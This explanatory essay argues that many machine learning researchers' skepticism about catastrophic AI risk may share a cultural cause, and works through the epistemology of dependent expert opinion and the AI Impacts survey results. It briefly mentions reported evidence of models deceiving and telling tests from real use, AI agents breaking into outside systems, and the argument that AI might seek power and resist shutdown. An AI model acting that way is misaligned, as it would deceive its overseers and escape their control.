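# Machine learning's professional culture as a common source of skepticism about catastrophic AI risk

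## The claim that many skeptics may count as few

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it, including chatbots and coding agents. Some scientists and executives warn that more capable systems of this kind could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

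Many of the people who build these systems do not believe the warning, and their doubt seems to matter more than most people's because they know the technology. If a thousand experts see no danger, it is natural to suppose that a thousand trained minds went looking for it and came back with nothing. But the thousand may have learned their subject in much the same way, judged ideas by the same tests, remembered the same disappointments and drawn pay from the same few employers. In that case their agreement may tell an outsider less than its size suggests. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

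1. Many machine learning researchers are skeptical of catastrophic AI risk.
2. One professional culture accounts for much of that skepticism.
3. Opinions that share a cause count for less, as evidence, than the same number of independent opinions.
4. Therefore the number of skeptical researchers overstates the evidence against catastrophic AI risk.

"Researchers" here means people who publish or build machine learning systems, in universities or companies. Safety specialists, who study how AI might go wrong and how to prevent it, are a separate group with their own culture. Opinions are independent when one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Ten people who each read a different thermometer give ten checks on the temperature, but if they all read the same one, they give little more than one check, however carefully they read it. The more strongly people's errors are correlated,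 the less evidence their agreement provides.

How much to discount the number of skeptics depends mostly on how much of their doubt the profession's culture explains. The discount is large if culture explains nearly all of the doubt, but hardly matters if it explains a tenth.

### What the skeptics doubt

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Researchers mean something close to this when they give their "P(doom)", or personal probability of disaster. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating P(doom).

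Of these outcomes, loss of control divides experts most visibly. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter. The report describes growing experimental evidence of deceptive abilities, including models' ability to tell a test from real use, but finds the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's abilities would scale up to a loss of control. The number of experts on each side matters because people rely on expert opinion when experiments cannot settle a question.

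"Skeptical" can mean at least four things, and the public statements of well-known skeptics show how far apart they are.

Some think the risk is negligible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind current AI, told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He blamed the year's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their models. Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

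Others think the risk is too distant to matter, and Ng also supplied the best-known version of this view. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, while he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. A person can hold this view and still grant that the danger is real. It is also the view that shorter forecasts would weaken most. By February 2026, Ng expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, to be decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. His timescale had shortened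 from centuries to decades, but in September 2026 he still called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science".

A third group accepts that there are serious risks but thinks the warnings overstate them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, grants in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines smarter than people will presumably arrive one day. But he objects that nobody has carefully explained how such machines would get from wanting control to killing everyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

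Finally, some skeptics consider catastrophic risk less urgent than other harms. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American in August 2023 that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography are the real threat, and that AI's potential to wipe out humanity is imagined. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company leaders advertise superintelligence instead of discussing faulty products. She also said that they lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law.

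Some people hold more than one of these views. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and also asks policymakers to put present problems first. But the views rest on different grounds, and someone can give priority to present problems while thinking a catastrophe fairly probable. Counting all four views together therefore exaggerates how much the skeptics agree, whatever the source of their opinions. The differences also limit what a single cause could explain. An employer's interest in avoiding alarm might help produce the belief that the risk is negligible, but it is a poor explanation of Gebru's position, since she accuses the employers.

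### How people enter the profession

Professional culture is a specific enough explanation to consider because people enter machine learning by much the same route. A newcomer usually begins with graduate study, often a doctorate of several years under a supervisor who already works in the field. Students are expected to produce papers, and the papers that matter most for a career go mostly to a few large annual conferences, where other researchers review them. A typical paper proposes a method and compares its score with those of earlier methods on a benchmark, a fixed task with a data set and a way of scoring results. A good list of accepted papers then leads to a university post or a job in a company's research laboratory, and people often move between the two. Ng was a professor at Stanford in 2010 when he proposed that Google train neural networks on vast amounts of data, and he went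 on to build AI at Google and then at Baidu. LeCun was for years both chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Nothing on this route requires anyone to study how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, and interest in some topics could hurt a researcher's reputation. Ng was already optimistic about artificial general intelligence in 2010, when the subject could get a person labeled a kook, according to TIME's profile of him.

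### Early explanations of the skepticism by its causes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and safety specialist at the University of Louisville, made an early attempt to catalogue the causes of this skepticism. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts skeptics into six types. Some are not experts at all. Some are experts in another area, such as computer vision, which does not make them authorities on safety. Some belong to skeptics' organizations and doubt things by habit. Some have not read the literature on AI risk, while others have met only weak versions of its arguments and rejected those. The last type has a conflict of interest, because their salary, reputation, funding and stock options all depend on AI development going ahead without obstruction. Yampolskiy compares the industry's reassurances with those of tobacco and oil companies. He also lists cognitive biases, such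 as optimism about one's own chances and a preference for information that confirms existing beliefs.

Yampolskiy's catalogue offers hypotheses but does not estimate how many skeptics belong to each type, and only some of the types help the argument that many skeptics may count as few. Laypeople and professional doubters are mostly outside machine learning, so their errors are not evidence about its culture. Optimism bias affects nearly everybody, so it cannot explain why researchers in particular would agree. That leaves narrow expertise, unfamiliarity with the arguments, and money. Later evidence gives some support to the unfamiliarity explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety.

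In 2017 the computer scientists Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that the chance of a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was exceedingly small, and that most researchers at the forefront of AI thought so. Yampolskiy replies that this misrepresents what researchers believe, and that their beliefs would not settle the matter anyway because facts are not decided by vote. He notes that most geologists were once wrong about continental drift. His second point is too strong. If expert agreement were worth nothing as evidence, nobody would need to ask whether it was independent. Yampolskiy also relies on agreement himself when he defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the "scientific consensus" on AI risk, by which he chiefly means the consensus among safety specialists. The numbered argument relies only on the weaker claim that agreement is evidence, and that its strength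 depends on how many separate judgments went into it.

To his credit, Yampolskiy discloses that he would gain if his own field grew. He suggests having juries of scientists from outside it judge disputed claims, which would be one way to get opinions that neither camp had shaped.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger came closer to describing a culture. In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, an essay for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) draws on ten years in the field and concludes that the main reasons are "cultural and historical". By 2012, on his account, several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. They focused instead on specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were quick to call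 them ignorant and their fears science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments either. The worry was also easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can show definitively whether a system would kill everyone.

This is one insider's recollection, and he had come to disagree with the people he describes, so he is not well placed to report their motives. The essay may be most useful for what Krueger admits about himself. As a newcomer he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he set it aside because he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. A poll of the field at that time could have counted him among the unworried, even though he was only deferring to other researchers and had no reason of his own to add. A poll like that cannot show how many others were doing the same.

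### What a cause leaves open

A common source for their skepticism doesn't make the skeptics wrong. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Nearly all chemists believe in atoms because their teachers taught them to, and they are right, since that teaching passes on the results of experiments. Researchers' doubts about catastrophe could have a similarly good common cause, because years of building systems that fail in dull and fixable ways may teach something true about what such systems can do. For the argument to work, it must be plausible that training and experience would have produced much the same skepticism even if the risk were serious, not just that they produced it.

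The skeptics' reasons need to be answered on their merits. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning that guests gave on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about questions such as how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun reasons that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage, and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. His career, employers and training have no bearing on whether these claims are true, and Koçak and colleagues expressly decline to say why any speaker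 argues as he does.

Skeptics explain away their opponents' views in the same way. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda. He named effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI, which he thinks makes its followers paranoid. Constantin reports that Ng believes the industry stokes fear for publicity and to shape regulation. If identifying the cause of a belief could refute it, these explanations would refute the warnings just as Krueger's would refute the doubts.

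As a rule for weighing agreement, though, the point applies sensibly to both camps. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Marcus quotes him as evidence of what the companies' own staff think, and it is good evidence of that. But the agreement of colleagues who chose the same employer and talk to each other every day should count for less as evidence about the danger.

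The discount reduces the weight of the skeptics' agreement but doesn't turn that agreement into a reason for alarm, because even a few independent doubters count somewhat against the risk. Someone who settled on a very low probability because so many researchers were unworried should move part of the way back toward the estimate he would have made without hearing from them. That estimate should rest on the arguments and the experiments.

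## How much agreement is worth when opinions share a cause

Since 2001, a few philosophers have debated how much a second opinion adds when it comes from the same source as the first. Their examples are small and mostly invented, involving gurus, exam cheats and people who judge the sex of chickens. But they are looking for the rule a layperson needs to decide how much the number of AI risk skeptics should count.

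### Followers who add nothing

The exchange began with Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, who imagined a layperson listening to two experts who disagree. The layperson cannot follow their arguments, so he might side with the expert who has more colleagues behind him. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. The guru may be quite reliable, and his disciples are then just as reliable, but even a thousand of them add no evidence to his opinion. Likewise, four people who repeat a rumor they all heard from one source add no evidence that it is true.

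Goldman proved the point with a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If a forecaster predicts rain before 80 percent of rainy days and before 20 percent of dry ones, her prediction favors rain by 4 to 1. Call the guru X, the disciple Y and the claim H. The guru's belief alone has this ratio:

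P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

To add the disciple's belief, multiply by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

A blind disciple is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 divided by 1, and multiplying by it changes nothing.

The proof also applies to people who sometimes disagree with X. Suppose Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The second ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y is more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. Y doesn't have to be fully independent of X for this, because Y could either reach an opinion separately, as a second eyewitness does, or hear X's reasons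 and look hard for flaws in them.

Scientists do criticize each other, and Goldman thought a layperson could often presume some independence among them. He still denied that the larger side always deserves more trust, because a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to switch sides. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person even if neither has influenced the other. Few machine learning researchers are anyone's disciples, but many of them could still lack independence because they took ideas from the same people.

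### Whether choosing a source counts

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind the guru case is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate, illustrate the objection with a weather forecaster. People who repeat her prediction may know nothing about the weather but a lot about her record. If several sensible people rely on her, a listener has more reason to trust her and to expect the cold day she predicts. Goldman's calculation takes the forecaster's reliability as given, but a real listener is usually unsure of it, and her following is evidence about her reliability.

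Coady is right that a follower can be a good judge of whom to follow. But the follower's choice is evidence about the source, and additional followers soon add little. Once a listener is confident that the forecaster is good, they add nothing, and her forecasts are still sometimes wrong. The followers may also have chosen her because they saw others do so. Coady himself defends going by the numbers only with qualifications, drawing on what economists call information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see the earlier choices. After a few choices in the same direction, it becomes sensible for each newcomer to copy them whatever his own evidence suggests, so later choices provide no new information. Krueger's early deference to established researchers fits this pattern.

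Adam Elga gave the principle its best-known form. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, had argued that people should give the same weight to the judgment of an equally good judge as to their own. If 99 equally good judges have assessed a question independently, their verdict should swamp one's own. That paper set aside, in a note, the question of how independent the judges were. In 2010 Elga supplied the missing rule, which is that a further outside opinion should move a person only as far as he counts it as independent of the opinions he has already taken into account. Elga called this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, who argues against Elga that people may often keep their beliefs when others disagree, accepted it too, and wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". In Kelly's illustration, a religion gains no intellectual support from a high birth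 rate among its followers. (The philosopher David Christensen uses the word for something else. "Independence" for Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, means judging a dissenter's credentials without relying on the reasoning that the dissenter disputes.)

Elga's earlier paper also gives a reason to expect dependence among opinions on a subject like AI risk. He observed that on tangled questions, people judge each other's competence partly by their views on related questions. Someone who thinks a friend is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants won't count that friend as an equal on abortion, so the people he does count as equals mostly agree with him already. Elga used this to show that respecting disagreement need not mean giving up every conviction. It also means that a researcher who asks the colleagues he most respects about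 AI risk will tend to hear agreement he could have expected.

Jennifer Lackey argued against the "uncontroversial" principle in 2013. An exam story from Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument. A cheat looks at the answers of three equally able students. Beth and Chad have given one answer and Anna another, but the cheat saw Chad copy from Beth. On Lackey's view, the value of Chad's answer depends on how he copied, even though it seems obvious that the answer shouldn't count. If he checked Beth's work, his agreement adds support. If he only satisfied himself that Beth was generally reliable, it still adds a little, for much the same reason that Coady gave. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and that is enough to explain why his answer is worthless, with no need for a special principle about dependence. Lackey also held that partial dependence does not make an opinion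 worthless. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who rely on the same new book. Each brings separate training to it, so a listener learns more from both than from one.

### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

Barnett answered with a case in which everybody is rational but the number of people who agree adds no evidence. Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two sexes equally likely. Without Dawn, the millions would justify 90 percent confidence that the chicken is male, the same as one of them would alone. This is true even if each of them discovered the method separately.

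Barnett concludes from this that what matters is whether someone who knew how these people form opinions could have predicted their agreement in advance. "In advance" means setting aside what the people actually concluded, since otherwise every known opinion would count as predictable. One opinion is completely dependent on another when an observer who was given the second could have been certain of the first.

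This accounts for Lackey's cases without giving up the principle. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement isn't guaranteed, so it counts as evidence. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone deserves confidence of about 0.83. If Chad copies her right answers and catches half of her wrong ones, his agreement raises that to 0.91. Agreement from an equally able student who worked alone would raise it to 0.96. But if Chad merely approves of Beth as a source, and the cheat already knows this, then Chad's copying her adds nothing. His approval would be just as informative if he had missed the exam. This also answers most of Coady's objection, since the followers' judgment of the forecaster is real evidence, but it is separate from their repeating what she says.

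Barnett shows that agreement can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In his example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure beforehand what he will write, and he is right more often than not. But once Beth's answer is known, his adds no evidence, because it reveals only whether he rolled a six. Chad is another example of Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. Even when agreement isn't guaranteed, it supports a claim only if it was more likely to occur if the claim was true than if it was false.

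Agreement alone does not show that opinions share a cause. Two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. Barnett therefore defines Beth's and Chad's opinions as independent if learning Beth's answer doesn't change the chance of Chad's, both when the claim is true and when it is false, however often they agree. Researchers who mostly dismiss catastrophic risk might do so because they share a culture or because each of them has noticed that the risk is small, and we can't tell which from the size of the majority.

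Barnett's example closest to a profession is that of Beth and Chad, two students who share a teacher. They never copy, but their teacher explains some topics very well and others confusingly, so they tend to get the same problems right and the same problems wrong. Their agreement is worth something between one opinion and two. By this analogy, whether agreement among researchers deserves much trust depends on whether their field teaches catastrophic risk well. When an argument has persuaded people, Barnett similarly suggests asking how likely they would have been to accept a bad one.

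Dependence between two people's opinions can also make their agreement worth more. Two able people who look for chances to contradict each other, or who are strong in different areas, will seldom make the same mistake, so an answer they both accept is better supported than one accepted by two independent people. Marcus has long criticized the AI industry and Ng has helped to build it, so their shared doubts about extinction are harder to predict from professional habit than those of two colleagues in one laboratory.

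Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, turns the idea of an expected opinion into arithmetic. Three equally successful gamblers are each 80 percent confident in the same horse. The first two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, while the third uses a mathematical system built on past results. The first gambler should learn nothing from the second, who said what he was bound to say. The third is different. The first gambler expected to hear about 40 percent from him and heard 80. Mulligan multiplies that gap by a weight, here 0.3, for how much independent insight the third gambler has:

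0.80 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.92

The weight and the expected figure are illustrative, but the form of the rule is useful because the listener adjusts to each opinion according to how far it departs from what he expected. If he knows that a profession leans toward dismissal, he should hardly react to one more dismissive member and should react more to a worried one. Likewise, he should react more to an unworried safety specialist than to a worried one. Mulligan also struggles to think of a real disagreement in which opinions are perfectly independent, and gives philosophers' shared training as one reason.

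### The effective number of independent judgments

Statistics gives a standard way to put a number on the loss. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same typical size, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). When ρ is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and when ρ is 1 they all miss by the same amount in the same direction. The effective number is how many fully independent people would give an average as accurate as the average of this group:

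effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, the usual measure of how widely the average would scatter around the truth. If each person's error has variance σ², the sum of *n* errors has variance nσ² plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *m* independent opinions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

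As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. This is because each person's error can be split into a part that everyone shares and a private part. Averaging makes the private parts cancel, since some people err high and others low, but it doesn't reduce the shared part. In this model, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. The last full row of the table uses 2,778 people, the number of researchers who answered a large survey of the field in 2023.

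| People asked | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 20 | 5 |
| Ceiling, 1/ρ | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If people's errors have a correlation of even 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two people, 2,778 judgments provide only as much evidence as about 97 independent ones. At 0.2, the first ten people provide most of the group's evidence, and going from 100 people to 2,778 adds almost nothing. At that correlation, five equally skilled people whose errors were unrelated to the group's and to each other's would provide as much evidence as all 2,778.

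The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate. It also uses one ρ for every pair, although two members of a laboratory surely share more than two strangers do. The second simplification is mild, because the average correlation across all pairs can stand in for ρ. Estimating ρ is a harder problem, because it describes errors, and nobody can compute errors about a catastrophe that has not happened. Any value for this profession has to come from indirect evidence about how its opinions vary. An effective number of five also does not measure the quality of those five judgments, which can still be strong evidence if they are good.

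### When unanimity loses its force

In the formula, each extra person who agrees may add very little evidence but never reduces the total. Extra agreement can reduce it if the listener doesn't know whether the opinions share a cause, because the agreement is then also evidence of a shared cause.

Suppose a professional culture has a 0.3 probability of making everyone dismiss the risk, whatever the truth. Otherwise people judge independently, and each dismisses the risk with probability 0.7 if it is small and 0.4 if it is large. If a listener hears *n* people, the probability that all of them dismiss the risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7ⁿ if it is small and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4ⁿ if it is large. The ratio of the first probability to the second measures how strongly unanimous dismissal favors a small risk. The last column gives the probability that the culture caused the unanimous dismissal, for a listener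 who began with even odds on whether the risk was small or large.

| People, all dismissing | Odds favoring "small" | Odds if all were independent | Chance that culture fixed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.6 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.07 to 1 | 269 to 1 | 97% |

Three people who all think the risk is small are slightly better evidence that it is than one person, but ten are weaker evidence than one or three. Even if the risk were small, ten people judging for themselves would rarely all say so. If each had a 70% chance of saying so, all ten would do it only about 3% of the time. So when ten do agree, by far the most likely explanation is that they took their view from the culture and would have held it even if the risk were large. Each additional skeptic adds a little evidence that the risk is small, but also makes it more likely that the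 whole group is repeating the culture's view. After the third, the second effect is larger.

A real profession is never unanimous, and this model handles disagreement badly. In the model, the culture determines either everyone's verdict or no one's, so a single dissenter proves that it had no effect. If ten people out of ten dismiss the risk, the odds that it is small are 1.07 to 1. If nine do, the odds jump to 77 to 1, which is too large a change for one dissenter to make.

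A better calculation assumes that the culture can make people more likely to dismiss the risk without determining their answers. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the culture raises each person's chance of dismissing the risk from 0.4 to 0.7 if the risk is large, and from 0.7 to 0.85 if it is small. Thousands of people answer a survey, and 70 percent of them dismiss the risk. That result fits either a small risk with no cultural influence or a large risk with it. The first situation has a probability of 0.7 if the risk is small, and the second has a probability of 0.3 if the risk is large, so the survey favors a small risk by 7 to 3. Asking another ten thousand people would measure the 70 percent more precisely but would not change these odds. Information about the culture could change them, such as whether people outside its influence give different answers.

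### Causes that track the truth and causes that do not

Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the culture would be just as likely to lead people to dismiss the danger if it were real. A shared cause tracks the truth when it is less likely to produce a belief if that belief is false. Good training does this, as with the chemists' belief in atoms, but fashion and pay mostly do not.

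Goldman worried about biases that affect whole disciplines, because laypeople have trouble detecting them. Asking a second expert or checking the first one's credentials won't expose a bias that everyone in the field shares. He suggested that a research community might habitually exaggerate its evidence to protect its funding, or might overlook some kinds of evidence because it had excluded the people who would have noticed them. To show the effect of money, he cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study their more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but a reader who counted only favorable reports would have been badly misled.

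In the fixed-verdict model, the culture could instead settle on dismissal with probability 0.3 if the risk is small and only 0.1 if it is large. With everything else unchanged, ten unanimous dismissals would then favor "small" by about 3.2 to 1 instead of 1.07 to 1. As the number of people grows, the odds approach 3 to 1, the ratio of 0.3 to 0.1. The number of people who agree then no longer matters, and the culture counts as a single piece of evidence. Its strength depends on how much less likely the profession would have been to adopt its view if the danger were serious.

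The same limit applies even when the shared method is reliable, as it is for the millions who watch a chicken's strut. Their method justifies 90 percent confidence, which is well worth having, but adding more strut-watchers cannot raise it to 91.

The training that makes each expert more accurate usually also gives them all the same blind spots. Suppose an untrained person's error variance is four times a researcher's, that untrained people's errors are unrelated, and that researchers' errors correlate at 0.2. One researcher is then as accurate as the average of four untrained people, and the average of ten researchers is still clearly more accurate than the average of ten untrained people. With sixteen people in each group, the two averages are equally accurate. In larger groups the untrained average is more accurate, because its errors keep canceling while the researchers' shared error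 remains. In reality laypeople share errors too, often from the same films and news stories, so this example is not an argument for settling the matter by opinion poll. But a layperson can consistently trust a researcher far more than a neighbor and still give the agreement of three thousand researchers little more weight than the agreement of a hundred.

Most shared causes of opinion make people's judgments more reliable on some questions than on others. Practical experience teaches machine learning researchers how systems fail, but it may also leave them all with the same untested guess about systems that don't yet exist. A single label for the whole culture, such as "reliable" or "biased", would therefore be too coarse.

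### What majorities are still worth

Jury theorems help to show when agreement has been discounted too much. These theorems, which date to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concern how often a majority vote is right. If eleven people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. The effect reverses when people are worse than chance. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time.

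*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) extends this reasoning to voters who influence each other. It addresses the argument that anyone who discovers disagreement should suspend judgment. Critics reply that the larger side deserves more trust, and defenders answer that members of a group depend on each other and may be less competent together than apart. Neither side had estimated how much dependence lowers a group's competence. The paper calculates that even the lower limit on the group's competence exceeds the average member's as long as dependence stays moderate. Majority support can therefore still be evidence for a view, although the result does not settle the wider dispute. For catastrophic risk, this is a reason to give the majority less weight but not to ignore it, provided that dependence is moderate and that researchers are better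 than chance on this particular question, which their skill at building systems does not guarantee.

In the fixed-verdict model, a majority can be right more often than its individual members, even though unanimous agreement among ten people is almost no evidence. Suppose there are eleven people and even odds on whether the risk is small or large, and a person is right if he dismisses a small risk or takes a large one seriously. One person is right 60.5 percent of the time and the majority about 74 percent. The majority's advantage comes from the cases in which people judged for themselves and usually split. A jury theorem averages over every vote a group might cast, so it gives the group's overall accuracy. Someone who has seen the actual vote has more information, and a suspiciously lopsided count can be weaker evidence than the average suggests.

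### Where the models stop working

The calculations so far represent a common cause by a single number, either a correlation or a probability that the culture has determined the verdict. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) shows that a single number can hide differences between kinds of dependence. Two doctors may agree on a diagnosis because they looked at the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. All three can produce the same correlation but have quite different effects on how much the agreement is worth. Machine learning researchers read the same published results, meet at the same conferences and have similar training, so all three presumably affect their agreement.

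Pilditch and colleagues work through the simplest case with two friends who predict a storm from weather reports that are right 80 percent of the time. The friends sometimes pass reports on wrongly, so one friend's prediction raises the chance of a storm from 50 to 68 percent. If the second friend read a different report, his agreement raises it to 82 percent. If both read the same one, it rises only to 76. The loss is smaller than many people would guess, because the second friend's agreement is further evidence of what the report said. But if a whole town repeated that one report, confidence could never pass 80 percent, the report's own accuracy.

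Intuition is unreliable when sources are dependent. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to see that sources sharing the same evidence are partly redundant, or that dependence can sometimes make evidence stronger. For example, if an instrument's reliability is in doubt, several matching readings from it suggest that it isn't just producing noise, and can be worth more than one reading from each of several instruments.

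Shared sources are harder to account for when we hear opinions secondhand. Suppose two friends tell Danny whether they expect a storm, and only Danny reports to us. It should still matter whether the friends read one weather report or two. But the standard tool, a Bayesian network, requires its builder to enter how likely Danny is to predict a storm given each combination of things he might hear. If Danny doesn't know whether his friends shared a source, those probabilities are the same either way, and so is the network's answer. To get a different answer, the builder has to work out the discount for a shared source and enter it by hand, although the network was meant to calculate it. Pilditch and colleagues show that this happens even with three people, every link known and no loops. Real networks are harder to model because nobody knows all the links, people pass opinions back and forth,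 and exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Simulations of social networks commonly get around this by treating each person's sources as independent, which counts the same evidence several times.

Many researchers are in Danny's position. A survey respondent has usually combined the views of colleagues, who had already combined the views of others, including some that began with the respondent. No formula can yet determine from the final answers how many independent assessments went into them. Figures like 97, 20 and 5 illustrate how much a small shared error can reduce the value of many people's agreement, but they are not measurements of this profession.

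## What surveys of AI researchers show about skepticism

The argument starts from the claim that many machine learning researchers are skeptical of catastrophic AI risk. Several teams have surveyed researchers about this since 2016, and the two best-known results are hard to reconcile. In a 2023 survey, the typical researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something about as bad. In a 2024 survey, only about 3 percent said they worried most about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. The 2023 result makes the claim look doubtful, since few people would call someone who sees that much risk a skeptic, but the 2024 result suggests that nearly the whole profession is skeptical.

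### A 5 percent chance of disaster

The 5 percent figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI may develop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In October 2023, the group emailed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals and whose address it could find. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

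Nearly all the respondents answered a question about AI's long-run effects on humanity. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent. The mean was 9 percent because some people gave much higher numbers.

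Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. In the basic version, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the other covered only disasters within 100 years.

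| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability researchers gave for a disaster caused by losing control of AI was 10 percent, twice the median for a disaster caused by AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more probable. Most of the gap comes from people's habit of answering in round numbers. The median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once more than half of respondents answer 10 percent or more. The share who did so was 47 percent for AI disasters in general and 51 percent for loss of control, close enough that chance could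 explain the difference.

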